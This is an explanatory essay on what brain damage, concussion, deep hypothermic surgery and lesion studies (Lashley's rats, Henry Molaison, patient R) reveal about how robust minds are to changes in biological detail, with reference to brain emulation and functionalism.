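# What brain damage, drugs and degeneration show about how much biological detail a mind needs

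## The argument from robustness and the concepts it uses

Most people who suffer a concussion recover with much the same memories, abilities and character as before, whereas a computer can fail altogether when one component breaks. Robustness is the degree to which a function continues when something perturbs the system that performs it. For a brain, a perturbation can be a blow, a cut, the death of cells, a drug, a drop in temperature or any other change to how it works. Human minds often survive perturbations that look severe, and some writers infer that a mind does not depend on exact biological detail. They argue that if the details can vary, engineers might build an artificial mind with a margin of error (a "fudge factor") instead of copying a brain perfectly. They also argue that conscious experience might be widespread among animals whose brains differ from the human one.

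Robustness alone does not separate brains from computers. It depends on how the parts of a system work together. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that in a computing machine "any error can vitiate the result in its entirety", though he estimated that only about 30 per cent of the steps were usually that critical. Living things, he argued, keep running despite malfunctions and correct them at leisure. He attributed the difference to engineering practice, in which engineers made every fault conspicuous because they did not understand their machines well enough to let them run with a fault. He saw no obstacle to a machine that tolerated a limited number of faults, and such machines are now common. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* (2022) gives the example of disk arrays that hold an identical copy in case something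 fails.

### Some anatomy

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses along a fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a pulse reaches a synapse, it usually releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to send its own pulse. The brain stores much of what a person has learned in the pattern and strength of these connections.

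The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain's two hemispheres, and perception, language and planning depend heavily on it. The thalamus, near the middle of the brain, passes signals between the cortex and other regions. The brainstem joins the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing and other vital functions, and neurons in its upper part keep the cortex in its waking state.

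Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022) concluded in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* that the upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single lesion (one localized area of damage) can cause coma. Meier (2023) writes in *Memories without Survival* that a lesion the size of a sugar cube is enough. Much larger lesions confined to the cortex usually leave a person awake. The amount of tissue lost is therefore a poor guide to how the damage will affect a person.

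### Five things that may or may not survive

"The mind survived" can mean at least five things, and damage can take one and leave another.

- Wakefulness is being awake as opposed to asleep, anaesthetized or comatose. It comes in degrees.
- Phenomenal consciousness, or conscious experience, is there being something it is like to be a creature or to be in a state. The wording goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Clinicians usually speak of "awareness".
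- Cognitive ability covers what a person can do with their mind: speak, recognize a face, solve a problem, learn.
- Memory and personality are what makes one person's psychology different from another's, including their recollections, beliefs, wants and habits.
- Being the same person is a matter of identity, that is, whether the patient in the bed is the individual who had the accident. No scan or questionnaire settles it.

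Patients in a vegetative state (many clinicians now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome") open their eyes and cycle between sleep and waking, but show no awareness of their surroundings. Retrograde amnesia removes memories of a person's past but leaves them awake. Meier describes the reverse case, in which a patient with a small brainstem lesion may never wake again, but the tissue that stores their memories and traits stays intact as long as blood reaches it. Meier uses this case against philosophers who follow John Locke in holding that a person lasts as long as their psychology does. By that rule the patient has survived, even if they never have another experience. The anatomy makes the case plausible, but nobody can confirm it by asking such a patient what they remember.

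Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) draw similar distinctions in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report on computer models detailed enough to reproduce the working of a particular brain. They list separately what such a model might achieve: typical human behaviour, one individual's memories and skills, conscious experience, and continuing the original person. They set the last two aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

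### The argument in steps

Let $M$ be one item from the list of five, say a cognitive ability such as recognizing faces. Let $d$ be one measurable detail of a brain, such as the number of neurons in some patch of cortex, and let $d_0$ be its value in a particular healthy brain. Write $B(d_0+\delta)$ for a brain that differs from the healthy one only in that detail, by $\delta$.

1. The healthy brain $B(d_0)$ has $M$.
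2. $B(d_0+\delta)$ also has $M$ for every change no larger than $\varepsilon$, that is, whenever $|\delta| \le \varepsilon$.
3. Therefore, near that healthy brain, $M$ does not need $d$ to be more exact than $\varepsilon$.

Step 3 is step 2 stated in reverse, so anyone who accepts step 2 must also accept step 3. People disagree about whether evidence from any patient establishes step 2, and about how far beyond the healthy brain step 3 can be extended.

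"Has $M$" also has to be read loosely, because the changed brain will not go through the same states, moment by moment, as the original would have. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow, and that stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision. But brains are always noisy, and people still think well. The ability to recognize faces has to persist, but a different answer on one blurry photograph does not count against it.

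As an example with invented numbers, suppose the patch of cortex holds 1,000,000 neurons in a healthy adult. Neurologists find patients who have lost 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 of them and still recognize faces, and others who have lost 400,000 and cannot. If all other losses up to 200,000 are harmless too, the margin $\varepsilon$ is at least 20 per cent and less than 40 per cent. This margin covers only losses, because none of the patients had extra neurons.

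Now suppose that a drug cuts the neurotransmitter in the same patch by 20 per cent, and that healthy volunteers who take it still recognize faces. This does not show that a brain could tolerate a 20 per cent loss of both neurons and neurotransmitter. There might be an undiscovered rule that face recognition works as long as the fraction of neurons remaining, multiplied by the fraction of neurotransmitter remaining, is at least 0.7. Either loss alone would give 0.8, which is enough, but both together would give $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the ability would fail. Margins measured one detail at a time do not combine into a margin for all the details at once, and anyone who copied a brain would get many details wrong at once.

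### How a brain can tolerate loss

Redundancy means having several similar parts that do the same job. In *Robustness and Recovery*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky imagined a machine with ten copies of every function. If an accident destroys half the machine's parts at random, the chance of losing all ten copies of a given function is $(1/2)^{10}$, or less than one in a thousand.

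Signals can also be redundant. Von Neumann compared two ways of sending a number of about a million. Sending it as a plain count takes a million pulses, and losing one hardly changes the number. Binary notation needs only 20 digits, but an error in the leading digit changes the number by about half a million. He thought nerves use something like the plain count, since a nerve that signals pressure does so by firing faster or slower.

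Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts or settings to produce the same function. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argued that it occurs throughout biology, from the genetic code upwards. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) gives the example of a person who can lift a cup with either hand, and so keeps the ability if one hand is injured. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, explains that degenerate parts usually overlap only partly in what they can do, whereas redundant parts are identical. The difference matters when parts are damaged, because a poison that disables one kind of cell disables every identical copy but may spare a different kind of cell that can do the same job.

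Plasticity is lasting change in neurons and their connections, including changes by which surviving tissue takes over a lost function. The brain has to rely on it because it replaces few dead neurons, and Minsky adds that fresh cells would be little use without the learned connections that the old ones had. Plasticity also takes time. Redundancy is already in place at the moment of injury, so a function that never falters probably owes little to plasticity, while one that vanishes and returns over months may owe it a great deal. (Philosophers dispute whether a function that comes back in poorer form is still the same function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* records.)

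### Three gaps in the evidence

Everyone who recovers from a brain injury still has a human brain, with living neurons that use the usual chemistry, so the evidence covers only brains close to normal ones. A person's recovery after losing 200,000 neurons does not test whether silicon could replace neurons.

To get further, people usually add functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, not the material that fills that role. On this view, pain is whatever internal state results from injury and produces the belief that one is in pain, the wish for relief and crying out. If that is right, the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different structures, which philosophers call multiple realization. Mogensen reports in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that many people conclude that the right software could make a digital computer conscious. But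 functionalism is an extra premise here. Its opponents include biological naturalists, who hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that ordinary computers lack. They can accept every recorded recovery from concussion without changing their view.

Compensation raises a different difficulty. Step 2 of the argument requires a brain that differs in only one detail, and a patient's brain a year after an injury differs in more than one. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein observed that damage causes direct changes and then indirect ones, as the whole organism reacts. *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* (2014), which takes up his work, describes the two kinds of change as a mixture that researchers can hardly separate.

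The invented example shows how this can mislead. A patient loses 40 per cent of the neurons in the patch, which leaves 0.6 of them, and stops recognizing faces. Over the next year the surviving neurons come to release 25 per cent more neurotransmitter, which brings the total to $0.6 \times 1.25 = 0.75$ of its original level, so the patient can recognize faces again. A doctor who counted only neurons would put the margin at 40 per cent or more, but without the compensation it is 30 per cent. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the ability to compensate is itself a kind of robustness. But that ability belongs to a brain that can still change, and a copy would have the same margin only if it reproduced the ability too.

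Doctors and researchers judge whether the mind persisted from the patient's reports and behaviour. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* (2024) notes that clinicians at the bedside assess both arousal and the content of consciousness from the patient's responses. This works fairly well for an ability like recognizing faces, because the behaviour is most of what researchers want to know. Conscious experience is harder to judge this way, and observers can miss it when it is present or infer it when it is absent. A patient who cannot move or speak may still have experiences, which is why *Different diseases, same circuits* (2025) defines consciousness as a capacity that can exist without any outward response. Other patients grimace or cry but show no awareness of their environment. According to *Can she hear me?* (2026), many clinicians consider these reactions reflexes that do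 not involve the cortex.

A patient who talks normally about their experiences gives much better evidence, but this kind of evidence exists only for humans. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, a survey of which creatures might be conscious, found that experts disagree sharply about which kinds of evidence other than human self-report are relevant at all.

### Missing parts and missing detail

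When a function survives the loss of a part, the part was not necessary for it, at least in that brain. This does not show that any particular remaining part is sufficient. Grady and colleagues describe rats that slept and woke for normal amounts of time after researchers had destroyed nearly all of their thalamus, so the thalamus is not necessary for wakefulness. But the cortex apparently cannot stay awake by itself, since without its incoming connections or other stimulation it produces slow electrical waves like those of sleep. In those rats, everything that remained, including the brainstem and body, was together sufficient for wakefulness.

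Even if a mind can do without each of several parts, it may not be able to do without all of them at once. According to the same review, no single neurotransmitter linked to wakefulness is necessary for it, and neither is any single group of the neurons that produce these neurotransmitters. Yet damage to the upper brainstem, where many of those neurons are close together, causes coma.

Losing tissue is also different from losing detail in the tissue. A surgeon who removes a lobe leaves the remaining neurons with their synapses, chemistry and timing. If the patient does well, that is evidence about how much tissue a mind needs, but hardly evidence that the remaining tissue could have been cruder. Similarly, Minsky's machine with ten copies can lose half its parts and almost always keep a given function, but a design error present in every copy ruins all ten.

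Evidence about how much detail a mind needs has to come from changes that reach the surviving cells, such as drugs and cooling, and from natural variation between working nervous systems. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* (2016) describes one form of that variation, parametric degeneracy, in which different combinations of cell properties, such as how easily ions cross the cell membrane, produce similar activity in a network. Because these properties work in combination, a value that works in one cell may fail in another, so a wide spread of values across healthy animals does not mean that each value could be off by that much on its own.

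## Concussion and surgery on a cooled, silent brain

A concussion upsets the chemistry of surviving neurons for days, and surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Both leave most of the brain's physical structure in place, so they help to show how much a mind depends on that structure and how much on uninterrupted normal activity.

### What a concussion does to neurons

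Concussion starts with a force that makes the head speed up, slow down or twist sharply. Animal experiments suggest that rotation does most of the harm, according to *Understanding the neuroinflammatory response following concussion to develop treatment strategies*, and brain function often suffers without obvious structural damage. The force stretches axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's pulses. *Genetic findings in sport-related concussions* gives rough thresholds:

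- If a neuron stretches 5 to 10 per cent beyond its resting length, its ions (charged atoms such as potassium and calcium) go out of balance for two or three minutes, and it fails to send pulses.
- At 15 to 20 per cent, stores inside the cell release calcium, and potassium leaks out.
- Beyond 20 per cent, the neuron tears.

The leak of potassium sets off a chain of further changes, which *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms* describes in this order:

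1. Stretching opens channels in the cell membrane, and potassium flows out.
2. This makes neurons release glutamate, a neurotransmitter that excites other neurons, in large and indiscriminate amounts.
3. Glutamate opens channels on neighbouring neurons. Calcium flows into them, and the disturbance spreads.
4. Pumps in the membrane work to restore the ions, which takes a great deal of energy. But the mitochondria, which supply that energy, are impaired, and blood flow has fallen.
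5. Activity drops, and the brain's metabolism can stay low for days.

According to *Genetic Factors That Could Affect Concussion Risk in Elite Rugby*, the potassium leak can last up to six hours, and calcium can help break down microtubules, part of the axon's internal scaffolding, 6 to 24 hours after the blow. Estimates of how long the whole disturbance lasts vary. *Concussion and the Sleeping Brain* puts the ion imbalance at one to four days. *Concussion in the UK* reports that glutamate activity settles within hours in animals, but that in one human sample the balance between glutamate and an inhibitory neurotransmitter stayed abnormal for days to weeks. Metabolism is typically lowest, and symptoms and cognitive problems worst, between days 3 and 10, according to *Pediatric Mild Traumatic Brain Injury and Concussion*. Much of this sequence comes from animal experiments, and *Concussion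 As a Multi-Scale Complex System* says the mechanism of concussion in people is still largely unknown.

*Concussion in Sports* reports that the brain stays metabolically vulnerable long after symptoms have gone and test scores have returned to normal. In *Metabolic changes in concussed American football players*, glutamate in the motor cortex was low soon after injury and matched that of uninjured players six months later. Another chemical, myo-inositol, was normal at first but raised at six months. So either the players' minds tolerated some lasting chemical change, or ordinary tests are not sensitive enough to detect its effects.

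After a concussion, the brain's ion pumps restore normal ion levels. Recovery therefore shows that a mind can survive a temporary error that the brain corrects, but not that a brain could work with the wrong ion levels permanently. A brain model with those levels set wrong would be more like a permanent concussion.

The harm from a second concussion also depends on how soon it follows the first. *Repetitive Concussions in Adolescent Athletes* reports that in adult animals, two concussions three days apart reduced the brain's energy supplies for longer than either a single concussion or two concussions five days apart. The second blow presumably did more harm when it came before the cells had recovered from the first. Clinicians use the term "second impact syndrome" for the serious further damage that a second concussion can do during this period. A brain's margin of error for a blow therefore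 shrinks for a while after each injury. More severe injuries also damage the brain's structure. Some researchers think that widespread axon damage occurs mostly in moderate and severe cases, and that concussion mainly involves axon injuries that cells can repair.

### Cooling the brain until the EEG is flat

At normal body temperature, a brain can go without circulating blood for only about three or four minutes before it suffers irreversible damage, according to *Cerebral Protection in Pediatric Cardiac Surgery*. Some operations on the aorta, the main artery from the heart, require stopping the blood for longer. In a technique called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons gain time by cooling the patient, because cold cells use less oxygen.

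A heart-lung machine takes over from the patient's heart and cools the blood. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), which shows the summed electrical activity of many neurons. Murashita and Pochettino's *Intraoperative electroencephalogram guided deep hypothermia* describes cooling patients until the EEG shows no waves and only then stopping the circulation. After the repair, the team restarts circulation and warms the patient.

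*Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) describes how the EEG changes as the brain cools. The waves shrink and come in bursts, and the gaps between bursts lengthen until the trace is flat. Researchers often define "flat" as less than 2 microvolts for two or three minutes.

The temperature at which the EEG goes flat varies a lot between patients. *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Stecker, Cheung and colleagues, 2001) reports an average of 17.8 °C in 109 monitored patients, with a standard deviation of about 4 °C. Only 60 per cent of patients had a flat EEG by the time they reached 18 °C or had been cooling for 30 minutes. A flat EEG was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling. In *Determination of brain temperatures for safe circulatory arrest during cardiovascular operation*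 (1988), the temperature measured behind the nose when the EEG went flat ranged from 10.1 to 24.1 °C.

How much time does cooling buy? Suppose that metabolism falls by a factor of $Q$ for every 10 °C of cooling, and that the time a brain can go without blood rises by the same factor. If it can last $t_{37}$ minutes at 37 °C, then at temperature $T$ it can last

$$t(T) = t_{37} \times Q^{(37-T)/10}.$$

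*Cerebral Protection in Pediatric Cardiac Surgery* reports that the brain's metabolism falls fourfold per 10 °C, which would extend a limit of three or four minutes to 48 to 64 minutes at 17 °C. *Advanced organ protection strategies in aortic arch surgery* reports that whole-body oxygen use halves per 10 °C, which would allow only 12 to 16 minutes. *Cerebral and Spinal Cord Protection Strategies in Aortic Arch Surgery* gives an intermediate estimate of 21 to 33 minutes at 14.1 to 20 °C, which corresponds to a $Q$ of roughly 2.7.

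### How patients do afterwards

Vuylsteke, Sharples and colleagues (2011), in *Circulatory arrest versus cerebral perfusion during pulmonary endarterectomy surgery (PEACOG)*, ran a randomized trial with 74 patients who needed surgery on the arteries of the lungs. Surgeons stopped one group's circulation at 20 °C for up to 20 minutes at a time. They planned to keep blood flowing to the brain in the other group, but had to stop circulation in nine of those patients too. Twelve weeks later, the two groups did equally well on tests of memory, attention and dexterity. Both did better than before the operation, perhaps partly because they had practised the tests.

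*Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (Hughes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found more problems. Of 170 patients whose circulation had stopped for less than 20 minutes, about 40 per cent had a cognitive deficit four weeks later, regardless of how cold they had been. However, a deficit meant a drop of at least one standard deviation in at least one of five areas of cognition, and chance alone can produce many of those. If random variation caused such a drop in 10 per cent of people in each area, and the areas were independent, $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 per cent, would have a deficit without any injury. The 10 per cent is invented, but the example shows why a comparison group matters.

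In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, Chau, Friedman and colleagues found deficits in 11 of 29 patients whose circulation was stopped and in 13 of 33 who had aortic surgery without a stop. The proportions are almost the same, so stopping circulation probably did not cause most of the deficits, although a study this small could miss a modest effect.

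Patients can also do well after longer pauses. Percy, Widman and colleagues (2009), in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, surveyed 29 people with mentally demanding jobs who had gone 17 to 54 minutes without circulation. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", they rated themselves 3.01 on average, and relatives or other informants rated them 3.00. But a questionnaire could easily miss a small loss, and 16 of the 45 people who received one did not reply. *Neurologic Recovery after Prolonged Circulatory Arrest in Surgery for Aortic Dissection* describes a woman whose circulation stopped three times, for 91 minutes in total. Four months later, her overall cognition was in the normal range, but her attention was moderately impaired.

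Across the 40 studies that McDevitt and colleagues reviewed, between 0 and 21 per cent of patients had neurological problems after surgery, ranging from confusion to paralysis. Reich, Uysal and colleagues report in *Neuropsychologic outcome after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults* that children have had long-term cognitive deficits after prolonged arrests. In a second paper on their 109 patients, Stecker and colleagues found that the risk of impairment rose by a factor of 1.56 for each extra degree of warming a patient needed before the EEG became continuous again.

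The memory losses are uneven and usually partial, which fits damage from lack of oxygen and from the surgery much better than it fits the electrical silence itself erasing memories. If silence erased them, every patient with a flat EEG would wake with no memory of their earlier life.

### Hayworth's argument

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth uses this surgery to argue that memory and personality do not depend on continuous brain activity. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) imagines a man with a bulging brain artery that is about to burst. A surgeon offers to cool him to 10 °C and stop his circulation for an hour. The man refuses because he believes his self consists of ongoing neural activity and would not come back, and he dies. Later patients have the operation and live normal lives.

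Hayworth distinguishes between a "point of view" self, which is what a person is experiencing at a given moment, and a "memory" self, which is everything they have learned: facts, episodes, skills, and habits of perception and temperament. The argument about the memory self goes as follows:

1. If it existed only as a pattern of ongoing activity, stopping the activity would destroy it.
2. Deep cooling stops the activity.
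3. Patients wake with their memories and character.
4. Therefore the memory self is stored in something that outlasts the activity.

Step 2 is not quite certain, because a flat EEG means only that the electrodes detect no summed activity. Scattered individual cells could still be active. Cooling to Hayworth's 10 °C would make silence more certain, but surgeons now rarely cool below 14 °C, according to *Neurological complications post aortic arch surgery*.

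Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, looked for signs of awareness in 36 patients. During the arrest they played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones. None of the 35 patients they later interviewed remembered the words, but three patients picked the right fruits when asked to name any three. Guessing could explain this, since the fruits are common and there was no comparison group who had not heard the words. Only nine patients had usable EEG recordings. During the arrest, three of those nine showed slow waves like those seen in sleep, though their traces were flat before and after it. Electrical interference could explain the waves. Even if some neurons were active, a little scattered activity could hardly have held a lifetime of memories, so step 4 still looks right.

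But cold also slows chemical decay, which limits what the argument can rule out. With a $Q$ of 2.7, an hour at 10 °C is equivalent to about four minutes at 37 °C. If a memory store faded over half an hour in a warm, inactive brain, and cooling slowed the fading as much as it slows metabolism, the store would survive the operation almost intact. The surgery is therefore strong evidence against the idea that memory is continuous firing, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it is a chemical state that needs regular upkeep.

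Weeks of abnormal activity do not necessarily erase memory either. *Protective down-regulated states in the human brain* describes three people who regained excellent cognition after their hearts stopped and they spent three to six weeks in a coma. During the coma, their EEGs showed bursts of activity separated by gaps. Because their neurons were still firing in bursts, these cases cannot show what would happen to a warm brain that was silent for weeks.

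### Does the same person wake up?

Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, accepts that the patient would wake with the same memories and behaviour, but argues that the person who woke would be someone else. In his argument, the patient's brain $A$ has a stream of experience $C$, and an exact copy of the brain, $A'$, would have its own stream, $C'$. If surgeons shut down $A$, replaced it with $A'$ and started $A'$, the patient would have $C'$. No measurement could distinguish $A'$ from $A$, so Solé concludes that restarting $A$ would also produce $C'$, and that the original self ends at any shutdown.

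This treats two exactly alike brains as the same brain. Solé needs $C$ and $C'$ to be different streams even though the brains are physically identical, so it must matter which brain is running. But then restarting $A$ is not the same as starting $A'$, and $C$ could return. If it does not matter which brain is running, there is no reason to think $C$ and $C'$ differ. Solé also says the stream must never be interrupted, which seems to mean that people die under ordinary general anaesthesia.

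Hayworth answers this kind of worry by saying that the momentary self contains very little that is unique to one person. He points out that a man hiking alone could lose the ability to understand speech to a stroke and not notice until someone spoke to him. The example shows that a feeling of continuity is a poor test of what has survived. It does not show that a person *is* their memories, a view he treats as partly a matter of personal preference.

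### How exact the structure has to be

Hayworth proposes preserving a brain in plastic, scanning it at a resolution of 5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), mapping its connections and estimating the type and strength of each one. A computer would then simulate the mapped brain, starting from a state like that of a patient waking from deep cooling. Surgery on cooled brains supports this last step because it suggests that nobody would need to record what each neuron was doing when the brain was preserved.

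The operation does not support the claim that the map would contain enough detail. One hypothesis is that memories need only the pattern of connections and their approximate strengths. Another is that they need the exact arrangement of molecules at every synapse. A cooled brain keeps the connections and, as far as anyone knows, nearly all of the molecules, so both hypotheses predict that the patient will wake up with their memories. When the patient does, the result does not favor either hypothesis. In terms of the margin $\varepsilon$ from the argument in steps, the operation shows a very large margin for a temporary loss of activity, but it does not test the margin for structure, because the surgeons try to leave the structure unchanged.

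Hayworth's case for the map rests on a different claim, that memories are stored mostly in the synaptic connections of the cortex and the basal ganglia (groups of neurons deep in the brain). That may be true, but it needs separate evidence from brains whose fine structure has changed, and concussion provides a little. In animals, brain injury changes the makeup of NMDA receptors, which detect glutamate and help synapses change during learning. People commonly keep their old memories after a concussion, so if the same change happens in humans, those memories may not depend on the exact mix of receptors. To work out how much the mix can change before a memory is lost, researchers would have to know how much it had changed at the synapses that store that memory, which memory tests don't measure.

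## Lesions and the removal of lobes

Surgery, wounds, infections and strokes can destroy brain tissue permanently. In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley concluded from experiments on rats that the amount of cortex an animal loses matters more than the location of the loss, at least for complicated learned behaviour. Evidence from human patients suggests that location often matters far more.

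### Lashley's rats

Lashley trained rats to run a maze without entering dead ends. He then destroyed part of each rat's cortex, let the animal recover, put it back in the maze and counted its errors. Later he examined the brain to measure the lesion. In other experiments he operated first and counted the rats' errors as they learned the maze. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes an experiment on 19 rats with damage to between 14 and 50 per cent of the cortex.

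Rats with larger lesions made more errors, especially in complicated mazes, and the position of the lesion seemed to make little difference. Lashley proposed two principles:

- **Mass action:** how badly an ability suffers depends on how much cortex is missing.
- **Equipotentiality:** within the region that serves an ability, any part can do the work of any other.

Biologists had argued for a century about whether different parts of the brain do different jobs. Pierre Flourens held in 1824 that the nervous system acts as a unit, but later experimenters found cortical areas with particular jobs. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, a debate in 1881 between Friedrich Goltz and David Ferrier seemed to settle the matter in favour of specialized areas. Lashley reopened it and defended a strong form of the opposite view. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*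 recounts Lashley's thought experiment of slicing off the cortex, turning it 180 degrees and letting the cut fibres join up at random. Lashley expected very little change in behaviour.

If he was right, the wiring between the cortex and the rest of the brain would have an enormous margin of error. But completely specialized areas could have produced the same maze results. Suppose that a rat finds its way using sight, touch, smell, hearing and the feel of its own movements, and that each depends on a separate patch containing 10 per cent of the cortex. Suppose also that losing any one patch adds eight errors. A lesion that destroys $k$ patches then adds

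$$E = 8k$$

errors. Destroying one patch adds 8 errors and destroying three adds 24, whichever patches they are. An experimenter would see mass action and equipotentiality, although no patch could do another's work. The numbers are invented, but the psychologist Walter Hunter raised an objection of this kind in 1930. A task that depends on a single sense avoids the problem, and Lashley himself found that rats without their visual cortex could no longer tell patterns apart by sight.

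Lashley also knew that mazes were hard to interpret. In notes quoted in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, he called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing" and compared the difficulty of analysing it to that of analysing how people learn calculus.

Some later results did favour general functions. *Looking at nerves, seeing the mind* describes work from 1937 by the Chinese psychologist Yu-Chuan Tsang, who removed half the cortex from infant rats in four different patterns. All four patterns damaged the animals' field of vision, and Tsang concluded that each part of the cortex has general functions as well as local ones. He also thought damage was much less serious in infancy than in adulthood.

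Roger Sperry, who worked with Lashley for five years, believed that individual neurons and connections have specific jobs. He had rotated the eyes of newts by 180 degrees and cut their optic nerves. The fibres grew back to their original targets, and the newts kept reacting as if the world were upside down. This showed that an animal may never learn to work around a wiring error, but the experiment tested connections from the eye to the midbrain, so it did not rule out flexibility in the cortex.

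### Henry Molaison

Henry Molaison's epilepsy was so severe that by age 27 he could not work. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both of his temporal lobes, which lie behind the temples. Scoville took out much of each hippocampus (a curved structure deep in the lobe), most of the amygdala (which is important for emotion) and nearby cortex that carries signals into the hippocampus.

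Molaison's seizures became less severe, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events, and he forgot people he had just met. He had also lost most memories from the year or two before the operation and some from up to 11 years before it, but he could still remember his childhood. His intelligence was normal, and he could hold a short list of numbers in mind as well as other people.

He could also learn new skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand only in a mirror. He strayed outside the lines about 30 times on the first attempt and five or six times on the tenth. By the third day he made almost no errors, although he did not remember doing the task before.

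These results are hard to reconcile with mass action. If any piece of cortex could perform the functions of any other, losing a small part of the brain should have weakened many abilities slightly. Instead, Molaison lost one kind of memory almost completely, but remained awake and conscious and kept most of his older memories and other cognitive abilities.

Even in the famous case of H.M., researchers misjudged how much tissue was missing, and for decades they believed he had no working hippocampus. After he died, a team cut his brain into 2,401 slices and built a digital model, which showed that about half his hippocampal tissue had survived. It also showed a separate lesion in his frontal lobe, which his surgeon, Scoville, may have caused by lifting the lobe out of the way.

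Molaison stopped forming new memories after Scoville removed half of his hippocampus, but that loss alone may not have been the cause. Scoville also removed much of the cortex that supplies the hippocampus, so the remaining half may have been healthy tissue without its usual input. The case therefore cannot show how much damage to the hippocampus alone would end the formation of new memories.

Surgeons still remove part of one temporal lobe to treat epilepsy. Patients may have more trouble recalling words or learning new information afterwards, but they rarely become amnesic like Molaison if the other hippocampus is healthy. The two hippocampi are partly redundant, so the effects of losing one are a poor guide to the effects of losing both.

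### A woman without a left temporal lobe

In most people, language depends heavily on the left temporal lobe, and adults who have a large stroke there often have lasting trouble speaking or understanding. A woman known to researchers as EG grew up without that lobe, probably because of a stroke before or soon after birth. She speaks normally and only learned as an adult that the lobe was missing.

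In 2022 Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues reported that EG scored normally on language tests. Brain scans showed that her right hemisphere responded to language much as the left hemisphere does in other people. Her left frontal lobe was active during other demanding tasks but did not respond to language. The team concluded that language areas in the frontal lobe probably need language areas in the temporal lobe to develop.

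So a brain can produce normal language with a very different layout. But EG's brain had her whole childhood to develop that layout, and an adult brain that suddenly lost the same tissue would probably do much worse. The margin of error for a missing lobe depends on when the loss occurs. (The same question arises on a larger scale when surgeons remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere.)

### Large frontal removals

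The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, helps people plan, control impulses and hold information in mind. In 1930 the neurosurgeon Walter Dandy removed a tumour and large parts of both frontal lobes from a New York stockbroker. The man could still converse and remember his past, but he became boastful, childish and easily distracted, and he never returned to work.

Later that decade Wilder Penfield removed scarred tissue from both frontal lobes of a young man with epilepsy. The seizures stopped, and the psychologist Donald Hebb found no drop in the man's intelligence-test scores. But an accident had injured his frontal lobes years earlier, so his scores before surgery already came from a damaged brain.

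Both men were plainly conscious after surgery, but the stockbroker's change of character was a serious loss that an intelligence test could easily have missed. Doctors have consistently reported personality changes in patients with damage to both sides of the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. Some of these patients share far too much personal information with strangers.

### Patient R

In several theories, three brain areas are central to self-awareness: the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain; the anterior cingulate, near the midline; and the medial prefrontal cortex, just in front of the cingulate. According to one hypothesis, the insula is the basis of all human awareness. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, tested these ideas on a man they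 call R.

A viral brain infection in 1980 destroyed about 90 per cent of R's insula and 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate across both hemispheres. It also destroyed the right medial prefrontal cortex, part of the left, and the inner temporal lobes. Like Molaison, R has severe amnesia. His intelligence is normal, and people meeting him for the first time usually notice nothing wrong.

The researchers gave him a range of tests:

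- **Mirror:** An experimenter secretly put black make-up on his nose. Fifteen minutes later he saw himself in a mirror, wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there.
- **Photographs:** He looked at 32 photographs, half of which included him, and made no mistakes on either of two days. When the researchers cropped the pictures to show only faces, he recognized himself in 8 of 16.
- **Control:** He moved a box on a computer screen while the program secretly took over for part of the time. His estimates of how much control he had were as good as those of healthy people.
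- **Personality:** He described his own character twice, a year apart, and his answers were slightly more consistent than those of a comparison group. But he called himself introverted, whereas his mother and sister found him outgoing.
- **Smell:** He had lost his sense of smell and denied it. He could not identify a lemon while blindfolded, but once he saw it he said he could smell it.

When an interviewer asked what it was like to be him, R answered, "Normal person with a bad memory… diabetic." His picture of himself seems to date from before the infection, probably because his amnesia stops him from updating it. So he kept a sense of self, but some of his beliefs about himself were wrong.

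R still had about 22 per cent of his left insula, most of which looked abnormal on scans. A defender of the insula theory could argue that this tissue was enough. Philippi and colleagues checked whether activity in the healthiest-looking piece rose and fell with activity in its usual partner regions. It did not, so the piece was probably not working normally. This makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the remaining insula was performing all the functions the theory assigns to the insula.

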